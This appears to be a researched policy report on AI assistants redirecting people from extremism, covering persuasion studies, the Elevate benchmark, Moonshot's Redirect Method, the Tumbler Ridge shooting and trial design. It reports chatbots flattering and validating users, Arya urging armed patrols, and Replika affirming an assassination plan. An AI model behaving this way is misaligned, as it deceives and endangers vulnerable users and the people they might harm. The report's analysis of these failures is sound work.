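Several studies have examined beliefs closer to those that matter in extremism. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to claims that have been central to hatred of Jews for centuries. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) and *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) report improved attitudes towards refugees and political opponents, respectively. In the second study, people talk to an AI representing someone from the other side, on the theory that even an accurate portrayal will contradict an exaggerated stereotype.

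Changing how people think about a group does not necessarily change what they do for it. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), adults from the majority group discussed Latin American immigrants with GPT-4o for five rounds. When the model emphasised a shared American identity, participants became less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. But the paper stresses the gap between this change in thinking and behaviour.

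Some evidence also suggests that argument can backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views held to them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This finding came from reading the conversations, and the researchers call it exploratory. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that belief fell even among people most certain of their conspiracy theory. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence can disprove a claim about a secret plot but can't settle a disagreement about values.

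#### Are the volunteers like people looking for extremist material?

The participants in *Just the Facts* resemble some of the users an assistant would redirect. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, so they had not volunteered to have their beliefs challenged, and many were firmly convinced. In the second experiment, even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to share the belief, the conversation challenging it lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation did.

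But the researchers kept only people who could describe a conspiracy theory, explain it coherently and pass attention checks. The analysis included 1,290 of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment, and most of the others were left out because they had not described a conspiracy belief. Someone who replies to every question with a slogan would probably have been left out too. Costello and colleagues accept that their participants may not represent the most committed believers.

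The volunteers had also set aside about 17 minutes for a study and knew that someone would ask for their opinion at the end. But a user who has just asked an assistant for a manifesto wanted the manifesto, may be angry about the refusal, and can close the window. In the first experiment's standard conversation, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words, which take around five minutes to read, whereas people who clicked on the American Redirect Method adverts watched for about a minute. Users already chatting with an assistant may be more patient than people who click on an advert, but we can't tell from the experiments how many would stay.

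They also measured belief, not interest in violence. A man may accept that there is no plot to replace the native population and still hate his neighbours. The results therefore apply best to users who are exploring an idea for a reason that evidence can address. They are much weaker evidence about members of violent groups, whose friendships, duties and perhaps livelihoods are tied to the cause.

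### Chatbots that agree with the user

The models in these experiments had instructions to challenge false beliefs. Ordinary chatbots may not have that aim, and some reinforce them instead. Arya, Gab.ai's fringe chatbot, was by far the worst in the tests by Dukić and colleagues. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one conversation about migrants and crime in which Arya wrote "Arm your household now" and recommended "a patrol group of trusted White men". Arya also sometimes added conspiracy theories that the tester had not mentioned.

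Arya's makers never designed it to steer people away from such ideas, so it is not a failed attempt at redirection. Nomi, a companion chatbot sold as a source of friendship, is a harder case. After ten exchanges with a tester who blamed feminism for harming men, it said, "I will no longer defend feminism." Companion chatbots were generally more likely than other mainstream chatbots to validate what users believed or felt. Developers who want a product to keep users feeling understood have a reason to make it avoid disagreement.

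Two analysts started with the same prompts for every chatbot and adapted their next messages to its replies. This made the conversations more realistic but less comparable, because an agreeable chatbot could draw different follow-up messages from a critical one. Arya's 180 responses came from only 18 conversations of ten exchanges each, and replies within a conversation tended to be alike, so these were not 180 independent tests. Even so, Arya's result is too extreme for this to change the overall conclusion.

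Many responses combined a correction with agreement. An assistant might dispute a crime statistic, for example, while telling the user that anyone who had been through the same thing would be furious with migrants. A better response would acknowledge the user's experience without accepting their explanation for it. "Losing your flat must have been awful" is sympathetic and leaves open who was to blame.

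Dukić and colleagues also discuss the man who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. The chatbot did not openly advocate terrorism, but its steady affirmation supported his belief that the assassination was a moral act. He might have acted without it, but the case shows how an assistant could keep a troubled person talking and avoid explicitly violent language without helping them.

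Claude consistently calmed conversations. It also encouraged testers to have difficult discussions with people they trusted, which is close to a good redirection. But the testers were pretending, so nobody knows whether a real user would have taken the advice.

#### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square have developed a benchmark, Elevate, to test this part of an assistant's behaviour. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's Mackenzie Rice says that most previous safety work on terrorism concerned practical help, such as attack planning or weapons. Her team wanted to study the earlier stage, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

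The team tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the simulated user mainly seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to decline or leave something out. In "expression" scenarios, the user talks about a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. The most basic of the three scoring criteria is avoiding "ideological escalation", which covers both endorsing ideologically motivated material and introducing it unprompted. Digital Public Square says the team based the scenarios on open-source research into extremism, and that the expert panel checking them includes practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent movements.

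This division is useful because a chatbot can have one skill without the other. A chatbot that refuses every question about explosives may still agree that an ethnic group has ruined the user's life. A test of only dangerous requests would miss this problem.

A chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges think it failed. If two of five judges thought a conversation dangerous, it would still pass. Rice argues for the majority rule because experts disagree about where harm begins in these early conversations. That is reasonable for comparing chatbots, but a company using the benchmark to improve its assistant should also read the conversations that narrowly passed.

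Test results can also depend on how testers reach a chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the ordinary chat window and others through the programming interface that automated tests normally use. The results differed greatly between the two. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced fewer delusions than ChatGPT-4o, so developers can reduce these tendencies.

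Declining to escalate is also only a minimum. In tests by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in late 2025, chatbots discouraged violence in 12 per cent of responses on average, while Claude did so in 76 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, but Claude's result shows that actively discouraging violence was already possible.

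### Hand over quickly or keep talking?

The case for a quick handover is that a counsellor can do things an assistant cannot, such as ring back next week, speak to a parent, or help someone find work and new friends. In workshops and interviews for *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism) (Blasiak, 2026), practitioners all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They worried that a single badly timed message, or discovering that a supposed person was a chatbot, could permanently put someone off seeking help.

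The rising risk scores in tests by Dukić and colleagues suggest that the longer a conversation lasts, the more chances an assistant has to go wrong. Blasiak writes that researchers know little about how long-term conversations with chatbots affect people's dependence on chatbots or trust in human support.

But a quick handover can lose the person. Many people turn down referrals, and even a carefully checked network like ThroughLine's can't make them call. Blasiak points out that a single click or prompt rarely leads to the sustained contact that might change someone's life, and that practitioners have limited time for those who do get through. People in the early stages of radicalisation may be ambivalent or afraid of stigma, and a chatbot that feels less judgemental could keep them interested until they are ready to talk to someone. There is some evidence that chatbots based on cognitive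 behavioural therapy make people more ready to seek help, but this approach is largely untested in extremism.

A user who is exploring an idea usually doesn't need to be referred elsewhere. The single-message result suggests that the assistant can provide much of the benefit in one well-argued reply, before the risks of a long conversation build up. Sending every user who mentions a conspiracy theory to a counsellor would waste the counsellor's time and insult most of the users.

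When someone is in distress, the assistant should immediately offer a service staffed by people and keep talking while the person decides whether to contact it. It can do both as long as it doesn't present itself as a replacement for the service. The conversation should focus on what is happening to the person and what makes it hard to contact someone, not on a list of facts, since the evidence about conspiracy theories gives no reason to respond to despair that way.

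When someone seeks the means to hurt others, the assistant can ask why they want it, but it should not rely on its own ability to persuade them, because none of these experiments tested people planning violence.

The assistant could reasonably refuse to write the manifesto for the 17-year-old, give him specific evidence about the population figures, and ask what had made him so angry. If he says he has lost his apprenticeship and spends all day online, a careers adviser may help him more than another argument about migration. If he says he and two friends have chosen a hostel to burn down, he needs a human to intervene, and the assistant should not keep debating demographics with him.

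## What harm can redirection do, and who is answerable for it?

Redirection can send people somewhere unsuitable, mislead them about where they are going, or treat innocent people as suspects. In 2020 Moonshot sent American searchers to a video by a man whose background it had not checked properly. Deception and wrongful suspicion are harder to count, because people who feel tricked or watched may leave without telling anyone.

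A company also has to decide when offering help is not enough and it should call the police. OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 but did not call the police, and the following February that person killed eight people in Canada.

### The man in the shed

Moonshot and the ADL ran their election campaign in autumn 2020, and it produced 1,330 engagements. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* gives "join Oath Keepers" (an American militia) and "bomb instructions" as examples of the searches the method targets. More than 600 people who had searched for content about armed groups may have watched a video by "Beau of the Fifth Column".

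Beau is a character played by Justin King, an independent journalist with a large YouTube following. He speaks from a shed full of camping gear and comes across as a calm Southern gun owner with progressive views. Someone tempted to join a militia might well listen to him more readily than to a civil rights organisation. In the video, he said that police are unduly suspicious of armed Black men and that people of all races need to work together.

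In February 2021 Moonshot received an anonymous complaint about King's past. He had written in 2017 that it was "imperative that we are capable of violence at a greater level" than would-be tyrants. Another of his articles explained why some people feel violence against police is justified. He had also gone to prison for his part in a scheme that brought mostly young Eastern European women to Florida illegally to work as resort maids. Researchers found his work on several sites they classed as disinformation, including one they said promoted anti-Jewish conspiracy theories. King denied being antisemitic and said his licence let almost anyone republish his articles. He described anarchy as an ideal and said he was not the sort of anarchist who throws rocks at the police.

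Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman, raised the case with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a House hearing that spring. Griffith complained that the campaign had steered searchers interested in violence towards a man with a criminal record, whose views he called anarchist and antisemitic. "Who is vetting the vetters?" he asked afterwards. Pichai said he was "disappointed" and promised to look into it.

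Nothing in the reporting suggests that the video made anyone more violent, or even that all 600 people watched it. King's writing about violence is a much better reason for concern than his conviction, which had nothing to do with armed groups. This audience had been searching for militias, and a viewer who liked the video could easily look up his other work.

Moonshot admitted that its vetting had failed but did not rule out using King again. Frenett pointed out that such programmes have long relied on former prisoners and reformed extremists, and said Moonshot was "comfortable working with people who have checkered histories" as long as it knew about their past. That is sensible, because a speaker with a spotless record may have little influence on this audience. But someone has to read a speaker's writing before the adverts run, and Moonshot learned about King from a stranger. Alex Goldenberg,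 an analyst at the institute that had traced King's articles, found Moonshot's response more troubling than the original mistake and criticised the whole experiment's lack of transparency.

King's own complaint was that nobody had asked him. He said he would have agreed if Moonshot had warned him, but he was worried about having his face shown to people Moonshot thought could be violent. The pilot had the same problem because it also relied on other people's videos. Green told the Brookings Institution panel that some of the people in such videos did not see themselves as part of any campaign against IS, so they might not have known who the adverts were sending to watch them. The extra attention could be much more dangerous for a defector or a citizen journalist with family in IS territory than it was for King.

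Vetting a video before sending users to it means checking the speaker's other work as well, and asking the speaker's permission. Vetting is harder with an AI assistant. A contractor can check a list of helplines, but when the assistant sends users to its own answer instead, nobody has seen that answer before the user does. The developer can only test similar conversations beforehand and examine some real ones later.

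#### Who takes the blame?

Google referred the newspaper's questions to Moonshot, and the ADL said nobody was available because of Passover. Mia Bloom, an extremism expert who has worked with the ADL, called the method a "Band-Aid" and, rather than blaming Moonshot, wanted technology companies to take responsibility for their own algorithms.

Frenett told the 2016 panel that Moonshot was a company rather than a charity partly because charities can hold board members responsible for mistakes, which makes it difficult to take risks quickly. He also said that Moonshot took money from several governments and private funders so that no single one could control it. This protects Moonshot's independence, but it doesn't help a searcher who ends up in the wrong place.

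The developer, a contractor such as ThroughLine, and the helpline similarly share responsibility for an assistant's referrals. When a reporter asked about ThroughLine's work, OpenAI confirmed the relationship and declined to comment further, according to Free Malaysia Today. The developer should be the first to answer for a bad referral, since it chose the contractor and is the only one of the three the user knows.

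### Adverts that hide their purpose

The pilot's most successful adverts looked almost like real IS material, and a few viewers asked whether one video was an advert for the group. The Los Angeles Times called the method a "bait-and-switch".

One defence of redirection is that nobody has to click, but its strength depends on the advert. Someone who clicks on "What is life like there?" and sees a resident's footage has received an honest answer. But if people click because an advert looks like the work of IS, they haven't consented to the quite different video they are shown, though the harm is small because they can close it.

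Green gave a different defence when the panel's moderator, William McCants, asked about the project's "Orwellian tones". She said that young men who had joined IS had not understood what they were signing up for, and that the group had taken their passports and phones when they arrived. Jigsaw was betting that people with better information would make better choices. She added that anyone could use the same tools, which were public videos and ordinary adverts.

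McCants then asked whether an IS supporter could use the same tools to promote the group. Green replied that Google's rules forbid terrorist adverts. The rule is easy to defend, but it means only people Google approves of can use the tools. That matters more when the target is a political movement that many voters support. Frenett said he worried about using the method on the far right, because in some countries views once considered extremist had become part of ordinary politics. Moonshot therefore planned to concentrate on people who were violent.

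Concealment can also backfire. Techdirt's *Criminalizing Teens' Google Searches Is Just How The UK's Anti-Cybercrime Programs Roll* quotes a report by the Scottish Centre for Crime and Justice Research on the British government's use of targeted adverts. The report says that people can often tell when someone is trying to influence them, and warns of "blowback", an angry reaction when they do. It adds that the adverts may introduce vulnerable groups to the ideas they are meant to counter.

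### What should an assistant tell its user?

Concealment is more dangerous in an assistant than in an advert because a person who asks an assistant a question expects an answer and may act on it. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix, and the assistant suspects that they want to make a poisonous gas. If it omits one combination and presents the list as complete, a user who only wanted to clean the bathroom may mix those products. The assistant can withhold quantities and methods, but it has to say that it is leaving something out.

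Concealment has few benefits to weigh against this risk. People changed their minds about conspiracy theories about as much whether or not they knew that an AI meant to persuade them. An assistant can be open about declining a request without revealing exactly which words trigger its safeguards, since that would help people get around them.

When an AI assistant offers a referral, it should say who runs the service and whether a human will reply. It should not promise privacy if the AI company's staff may read the conversation or pass it to the police.

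A bill now before Canada's parliament, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would make some of this compulsory. Companies running the chatbots it covers would have to take steps to stop them posing as humans or licensed professionals, and guard against "manipulative engagement techniques" that encourage emotional attachment and social withdrawal. They would also have to publish guidelines describing how they handle harmful content, threats and suicidal thoughts. Few people read such guidelines before they are in trouble, so a sentence of explanation in the conversation would probably help more.

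### Who comes under suspicion?

The pilot's keywords included religious questions such as "Fatwa for jihad in Syria". Muslims are more likely than other people to search for such things for innocent reasons, so the keyword list can single them out without recording anyone's religion. The 2019 American campaign also had far more keywords for Islamist extremism than for white supremacism, perhaps partly because Arabic words can be spelled many ways in English. Even so, a longer list creates more opportunities to mistake an ordinary Muslim's search for a warning sign.

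Jigsaw replied that it targeted searches and kept no profiles. That is a good answer for an advert that the searcher can ignore. Nobody appears to have measured how many Muslims saw the adverts for no good reason, or asked them how they felt.

The reply is less convincing when adverts are part of a police operation. Techdirt describes how the NCA's Cyber Choices programme, which began in 2015, looked for young people whose online activity suggested an interest in cybercrime. Officers visited them and their parents, and used what they learned to help shape adverts aimed at gamers aged 14 to 20. The adverts warned these gamers that the NCA would act against them if they bought an attack. The Scottish researchers compared this cycle to commercial market research, in which the people targeted supply data but have little say in the policy. The researchers preferred working with communities to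 targeting individuals.

Techdirt's headline exaggerates. Seeing an advert does not make anyone a criminal, and the article does not show that a search alone led to a home visit. But a 14-year-old who sees a police warning after looking up a word from a gaming forum has no way of knowing that.

AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since most flags for violence are likely to be wrong. The harm depends on what the company does next. A novelist who is shown an unnecessary helpline number loses a few seconds, but a novelist whose account is suspended may lose months of drafts. If the company reports the novelist to the police, officers may read private conversations or turn up at the door. Companies should require stronger evidence for actions that can do more harm, so a signal that is good enough for offering help may be far too weak for a police report.

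VOX-Pol recommends that AI companies and social media platforms share warning signs. This could help them notice an extremist who moves between services, but a mistaken flag could also follow an innocent person from one service to another. VOX-Pol also criticises generic categories of "violent extremist content" for ignoring how language and symbols differ between movements. More context should help distinguish a historian from a recruit, but it could also lead a company to treat someone's language or religion as evidence, unless the company checks whether its detector makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

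### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker, who also died, had used ChatGPT.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system had flagged the attacker's account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account used by the same person and reported it to them.

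A ban is close to the opposite of redirection, because it ends the conversation without sending the person anywhere else. In this case, the user kept using ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary's letter does not say what the user discussed on that account, or whether ChatGPT had offered them help on either one.

OpenAI said it had relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. Its reviewers now consider that someone may be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, a method or a date, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local helplines when it knows where a user is.

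The new criteria would have caught this user, but that is weak evidence that they are good, because reporting everyone who mentions violence would have caught the same person. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI now reports and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous.

O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", but OpenAI did not respond when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. Solomon said the company had agreed to apply the new standards to earlier cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that Solomon had also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

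#### The dispute over the records

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's account and chose not to tell the police. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

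The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. In October OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have sound legal reasons, and it has to protect other users' privacy. But unless the public can see the conversations, it cannot tell whether OpenAI's reviewers missed an obvious threat or made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

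### What would Canada's bill require?

The Logic reported that federal ministers warned OpenAI after the shooting that they would legislate if it did not change quickly. In June 2026 the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt themselves or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service. The service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human.

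This goes beyond the referral laws in California and New York, because it covers people who threaten others. It would also rule out sending someone to a helpline that has closed for the night. But it can only work if suitable services exist. A doctor from a Toronto children's hospital told MPs that Canada should make mental health services more widely available, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) notes that this is a provincial responsibility. A man who threatens to kill his brother may also need someone with different training from a suicide counsellor.

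The bill is much less definite about reports to the police. Companies would have to submit a safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for reporting a possible killer, so this provision alone would not require them to have any. They would also have to state how many reports they had made and to which police forces. The published version of the plan would leave out the circumstances of each report to protect investigations. Even a yearly total would be useful, since it would show how many reports OpenAI made under its looser criteria.

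GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, says a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police. It puts the maximum penalty for companies that break the law at 20 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Users would also get a way to report that a chatbot had mishandled a crisis, and a contact person for complaints, so someone who received a bad referral would know where to start.

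CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, has argued that restricting access to chatbots does not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. British Columbia welcomed an online safety bill but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, the province asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026).

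Others worry that companies would report too much. An Epoch Times opinion piece on the bill's chatbot rules argues that unclear duties and large fines would give companies every incentive to protect themselves. It also asks what happens when companies become intermediaries between users and the police. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, lists privacy, free expression and equality among the rights it may affect.

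Much about the bill could still change. The law professor Geist (2026) told MPs in December, in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, that it leaves many issues to later regulations. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

### Does fear of being reported stop people seeking help?

Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, thinks governments could make matters worse by pressing companies to cut off users who have sensitive conversations. Free Malaysia Today cites a 2025 New York University study that found stricter moderation under pressure from law enforcement had driven extremist sympathisers to less regulated services such as Telegram. Taylor said any decision to let ThroughLine's planned tool alert the authorities would take into account the risk of provoking someone.

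Fear of the police affects some people who need help. It was one of the worries Koko addressed in its crisis-line trial, and some of reThink's callers thought they were about to be arrested. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Neither project measured how many people stayed silent because of this fear, and the Telegram study examined social media moderation, not reports about private conversations with an assistant.

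Whether reporting prevents more attacks depends heavily on how many people it deters from confiding. Suppose ten people who would otherwise attack someone confide in an assistant. Offers of help dissuade two, and reports to the police would stop four others. If reporting deters nobody from confiding, it raises the number of attacks prevented from two to six. If it deters half of the ten, the assistant and the police together prevent about three attacks, which is still better than two. With these invented figures, reporting does worse only if it deters more than two-thirds of the would-be attackers from confiding.

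That calculation leaves out people who were never going to attack anyone. A mother who has frightening thoughts about hurting her baby, or a teenager who fantasises about revenge on a bully, may need to tell someone but not dare to if the assistant could call the police. If thousands of such people stopped asking for help, the harm could outweigh the attacks prevented, and it would not appear in a company's records.

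A company can reduce this harm by reporting only when it has specific evidence that someone is in serious danger, and by explaining that rule in plain language. It should not treat accepting a referral as a reason for suspicion. Users should also know whether a helpline passes anything back to the company, so that they can speak to a counsellor without wondering who else will find out what they said.

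## How could redirection by an assistant be tested properly?

An AI company could test redirection with a randomised trial. Its assistant would withhold dangerous content from every user and randomly vary only what it offers instead. Within weeks, the company could learn which offer leads fewer people to ask again, or more people to contact a helpline. It could not learn whether an offer prevents attacks, because attacks are very rare and happen where the company cannot observe them.

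### What a company can and cannot see

Moonshot could compare two Redirect Method adverts by their clicks, but the organisers lost track of people once they stopped watching the videos. An AI company can follow a signed-in user for as long as they use the account. It can see whether someone accepts the offer of a safer resource, rewords the request, changes the subject or leaves, and whether they ask for the same thing three weeks later. It can therefore compare two replies by what people do over the following month.

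A proper test would randomly assign users to different replies, so that similar groups of people receive each one. Ordinary conversations aren't enough because the users who get refusals may differ from those who don't. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports an early finding from a team at Oxford that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which wording would reduce the pushback, since people who make requests that Claude refuses may be more argumentative to begin with.

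The company still cannot see a phone call, a talk with a friend, a Google search or a conversation with another chatbot. It may not recognise the same person on a second account, as OpenAI found after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

A helpline could fill part of this gap. The Dutch helpline is anonymous, so Van der Burgt and colleagues could not see who got in touch later. A trial could give each group its own phone number for the same helpline, which could then count the calls to each number without telling the company who had called. The count would miss people who looked up the main number themselves.

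### A trial in five steps

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant should ask people what makes it hard for them to contact a helpline.

1. The trial includes adults who mention suicidal thoughts and ask for a method. The assistant declines to give one, whichever group they are in.
2. A computer randomly assigns each account to one of two groups. The assistant gives both groups the same helpline and offers to keep talking. In one group, it also asks what makes getting in touch difficult and responds to the answer.
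3. Before the trial starts, the company publishes its main outcome, the number of users it needs and its plan for analysing the results. The main outcome might be the share of users who ask for a method again within 30 days.
4. The company follows every account for 30 days and counts each user in their original group, even if they closed the chat before reading the offer.
5. Independent researchers check the assignment, repeat the analysis and publish the result, whatever it is.

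The computer should assign accounts rather than conversations, because someone who saw both versions would not belong clearly to either group.

Fixing the main outcome in advance stops the company from choosing whichever result looks best. If two replies had the same effect and the company tested 20 independent outcomes, it would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck.

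Counting everyone matters because people who stay to read an offer are probably more open to it. Van der Burgt and colleagues expected about 10 per cent of participants to drop out, but more than a third did. An AI company would have less trouble with dropout because it can count repeat requests without asking anyone to finish a questionnaire. It should still check whether more accounts become inactive in one group than in the other. Jahani and colleagues did this in Nigeria, where 7,018 of 80,154 accounts became inactive or inaccessible, with no significant difference between the groups.

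An independent committee should also look at the results partway through and stop the trial if one reply is clearly doing harm.

### Why both groups should get help

Comparing an offer of help with a bare refusal would be the simplest test and the easiest to interpret, but the company would have to withhold a crisis line from suicidal people. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis services, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Some callers might have felt better anyway, since people tend to call when they feel worst, but these findings are still a good enough reason not to withhold the number.

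Comparing two forms of help avoids the problem, as long as nobody knows beforehand which is better. The Dutch trial did this, and people who already expected to contact the helpline went straight to its contact details.

However, such a trial shows only which form of help works better, so equal results could mean that both helped or that neither did. For low-risk requests, the company could reasonably include a group that gets no alternative. A user who wants an insulting limerick about a colleague loses little if the assistant declines without suggesting a kinder one.

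Researchers can also learn about the helpline itself without denying it to anyone. In a randomised encouragement design, they randomly vary how strongly they encourage people to use a service that is open to everyone. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* describes using this design to test a radio talk show in Nigeria. Suppose that asking users about their difficulties raises the share who contact the helpline from 16 to 20 per cent and lowers the share who ask for a method again from 20 to 19 per cent. If the extra contacts caused the whole reduction, they prevented one repeat request for every four extra people who made contact. That is a big assumption, because the question itself may calm some people who never call.

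### How many users would a trial need?

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people expected to have the outcome in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, meaning two equally good replies would appear to differ in only one trial in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the trial would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five.

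If the new reply cuts repeat requests from 20 to 18 per cent, the calculation is:

2.8² × (0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,000

| Outcome | Standard reply | New reply | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| Asks again | 20% | 19% | 25,000 |
| Asks again | 20% | 19.5% | 100,000 |
| Contacts a helpline | 39% | 49% | 380 |
| Contacts a helpline | 36% | 40% | 2,300 |
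| Commits an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 4.7 million |
| Commits an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 | 149 million |

The figure of 6,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the new reply reduces repeat requests by a tenth. Jahani and colleagues cite evidence that digital messaging campaigns typically change behaviour by 1 to 5 per cent. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so an effect of that size would require at least 25,000 people in each group. A large company could manage even a trial of 200,000, which is a sixth of the number of people who, by OpenAI's estimate, tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent in a week.

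The formula also helps to interpret the Dutch result. Van der Burgt and colleagues planned for 388 people in each group, hoping to detect a rise in the click rate from 39 to 49 per cent, based on the Koko trial. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for their result runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 4. This rules out the ten-point improvement they were looking for, but not one of about four points.

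An effect on attacks would be much harder to detect. If one in 100,000 redirected users would otherwise commit an attack, and a better reply halved that rate, the company would need 4.7 million people in each group to detect the difference. It would then be comparing about 47 attacks with 24. All 9.4 million would have to be users whose requests had triggered a redirection, and the company would have to learn of every attack and match it to an account. If it could match only half of them, it would need twice as many people. A change of wording is also likely to prevent far fewer than half of attacks, and a smaller effect would take even more people to detect.

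### How intermediate outcomes can mislead

Trials have to rely on intermediate outcomes, such as repeat requests or calls to a helpline. These are useful only if improving them also reduces harm.

Repeat requests can fall because people stop using the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people get a friendly reply and 1,000 get a stern one. In the friendly group, 200 ask again and another 200 stop using the assistant, compared with 180 and 300 in the stern group. The stern reply appears to have done better, but it led 100 more people to leave, and the company can't see what they do next. Among those who stayed, 26 per cent asked again after the stern reply and 25 per cent after the friendly one. The company should always publish the number who left alongside the number who asked again.

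The count of repeat requests also depends on the detector. If one reply explains too precisely why the assistant declined, users may learn to phrase the request so that the detector misses it. The recorded count would then fall while the real number stayed the same.

Satisfaction would be an even worse main outcome, since the participants studied by Nahar and colleagues preferred false answers to refusals.

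As a safeguard, the company could ask a smaller group of volunteers how distressed they are and whether they looked for the same information elsewhere. If the reply that reduces repeat requests also leaves these volunteers less distressed and less likely to search elsewhere, the company has better reason to trust the count of repeat requests from the larger group.

### Simulated users and former extremists

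A company can test a reply on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person, before trying it on real people. The Elevate benchmark does this for conversations about grievances. Such tests are cheap and put nobody at risk.

Results from simulated users may not match how people behave. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer service tasks. The simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on simulated users could therefore choose a reply that works badly for those speakers.

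*MirrorBench* (2026) notes that simulated users can be long-winded, drift out of their role and lose track of their assigned goals. It also cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. A person in despair is harder to imitate than a customer returning a purchase. Simulated users are good for finding replies that leak dangerous details or encourage a grievance, but they can't show whether a real person would call a helpline.

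Former extremists can help judge how a reply would sound to someone in a violent movement. Helmus and Klein suggested consulting them about the Redirect Method's videos, and RAND's *Violent Extremism in America* describes interviews with former extremists and their families, so such people can be found. A company could show them two replies and ask which one they would have ignored at the time. Their answers would be most useful for spotting phrases that sound false or insulting, but they would be judging in hindsight, so their preferences cannot replace a trial.

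Researchers can also recruit participants openly. In Indonesia, RAND recruited young people through Facebook and randomly assigned them to see either posts against extremism or unrelated ones. Volunteers can report their attitudes, which a company's records don't contain, but few people planning violence are likely to sign up.

### Privacy and consent

A trial that measures repeat requests needs only a random code for each account, its trial group, and the dates on which the detector flagged a request, so nobody has to read the conversations. Even this data is sensitive, because it records that someone may have been suicidal. The company should keep it separate from names and advertising data, and delete it on a date announced in advance.

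IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that one company may store flagged conversations for up to two years and its safety classifier scores for seven. A 30-day trial is no reason to keep similar records that long.

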